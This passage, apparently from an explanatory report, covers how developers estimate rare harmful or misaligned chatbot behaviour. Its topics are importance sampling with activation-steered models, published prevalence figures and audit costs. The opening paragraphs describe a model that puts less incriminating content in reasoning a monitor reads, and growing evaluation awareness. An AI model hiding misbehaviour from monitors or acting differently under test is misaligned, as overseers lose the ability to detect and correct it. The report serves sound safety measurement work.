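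OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning had shown such awareness, and GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but it can't rule out awareness that the model didn't express. The flags have the same weakness, because the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

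OpenAI considers another check more informative. It showed a judge model the real ending and the simulated ending of a task and asked which was real. The judge chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Metagaming was also about equally common in the simulation and in production. But evaluation awareness may be growing. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

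### Harms too rare for a random sample

Uniform sampling fails for very rare harms, however realistic the simulation. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Spotting an unfamiliar problem takes more than one case, so Williams and colleagues claimed only that their audit of 700,000 conversations would catch new misbehaviour with a rate of at least 0.003%. This claim assumes that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times or more.

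They suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for it, which is weighting by known probabilities again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the same idea to a single prompt, using the altered model described earlier. From k of the altered model's answers, the estimate of the original model's chance of a harmful answer is

ĥ = (1/k) × Σ yᵢ × P(answer i | original model) / P(answer i | altered model)

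Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives the same harmful answers 20% of the time. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005. The estimated harm rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones.

To alter a model, the researchers took the average difference between its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and added it while the model was writing. Adding too much would produce answers that the original model would almost never write, and a few answers with extreme weights would then dominate the estimate. They therefore mixed in the original model's word probabilities and switched back to the original model after the opening words. They used a trial on a tenth of the requests to choose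 how much of the difference to add, how to mix the probabilities and when to switch.

The method also needed fewer samples for harmless but leading questions that might elicit flattery or invented facts. But some of its estimates are too small to check. For one request, it estimated a 5 in a trillion chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer.

Estimating a harm rate still requires each prompt's share of traffic. Precise estimates for individual prompts can help a lot or not at all, depending on how harm is spread over that traffic. For example, two chatbots could both have a harm rate of 0.1%. If every prompt to the first has a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, an exact estimate for a single prompt gives the harm rate. If one in 1,000 prompts to the second always produces harm and the others never do, exact estimates for 5,000 random prompts are no better than one answer to each,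 because the only uncertainty is how many of the harmful prompts the sample includes.

The researchers tested fixed sets of prompts, and they name estimates for ordinary user prompts as a valuable next step. They can also forecast the worst case among n future prompts:

P(at least one prompt has h above τ) = 1 − P(h ≤ τ)ⁿ

where h is a prompt's chance of a harmful answer and τ is a chosen threshold. If one prompt in 10,000 is above the threshold, the chance of meeting such a prompt among the next 10,000 is 63%. If users send these prompts ten times as often as the test set suggests, the chance is almost 100%. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, which developers have but outside testers usually don't.

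### Prevalence figures that developers have published

Several developers published figures from ordinary traffic in 2025 and 2026. The figures differ in what they count and in how much is known about the sampling.

| Source | What the figure counts | Rate | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Not stated |
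| OpenAI, October 2025 | Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | Not stated |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2026 | Claude.ai conversations with severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 1.5 million random conversations |
| Stamatis and colleagues, 2026 | Ash conversations with a confirmed risk that the classifier missed and no crisis resources | 0.015% | 20,000 random conversations, with clinicians reviewing cases flagged only by the judge |
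| Williams and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4 answers with disallowed sexual content | 0.11% | Uniform sample of eligible ChatGPT traffic |
| Williams and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4 answers that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 0.005% | Uniform sample of eligible ChatGPT traffic |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Simulated GPT-6 Astra coding tasks with serious misaligned behaviour | 0.063% | 54,218 internal tasks with a tool call and a workspace that OpenAI could reconstruct |

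OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that an update had reduced undesired responses in conversations involving such distress by 65% to 80%, but it did not publish the rates before or after. A 65% reduction could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, so readers can't calculate the harm rate from it. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed on whether they were undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

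Dividing one published figure by another can give a meaningless result. In October 2025, about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and in March 2026, 0.005% of GPT-5.4's answers reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Dividing the second figure by the first gives one half, but this is not the share of users in such a crisis who get a harmful answer. The figures come from different models and months, and paranoid beliefs can appear in messages without signs of psychosis or mania. The later figure also leaves out much of the traffic.

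### Reviewer time, privacy and excluded traffic

If a review takes two minutes, the audit of 5,000 unflagged conversations takes about 167 hours. Reducing the typical error to 100 harmful conversations, a tenth of the true total, would take about 74,000 reviews without the classifier and 29,000 with it. A developer could instead repeat the 5,000 reviews every month. After a year the typical error would be about 115 even without the classifier, but the result would be an average for the year, and the chatbot would probably have changed several times by then.

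Automated graders make far larger samples practical, but GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers about self-harm at a rate of only 3.7 per 100,000, so a grader that wrongly flagged even one in 25,000 harmless answers would produce more false alarms than there were unsafe answers. People can recheck every flagged answer, since there are few of them, but they also have to read a random sample of the answers that passed to find out what the grader missed. This is a two-phase design, with automated grading as the first phase and human review as the second. Most of the remaining error will come from harmful answers the grader missed.

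Random audits also intrude on people who never asked for a review, whereas a user who flags a conversation has at least drawn attention to it. OpenAI excluded users who had not allowed such use of their data, automatically removed identifying information, and published only aggregate results. These protections are reasonable, but any conversation they exclude has a selection probability of zero.

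No weight can correct for traffic that an audit excludes, so the audit's rate applies only to the traffic it covers. Suppose an audit covers 80% of a chatbot's conversations and finds a harm rate of 0.1%. If the other 20% are equally harmful, the overall rate is also 0.1%, but if they are five times as harmful, it is 0.18%. Without any assumption about the excluded conversations, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.08% to 20.08%. A developer can narrow this range, for example by asking a random sample of business customers or temporary-chat users for permission to review a conversation. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the developer would also have to report how many refused.
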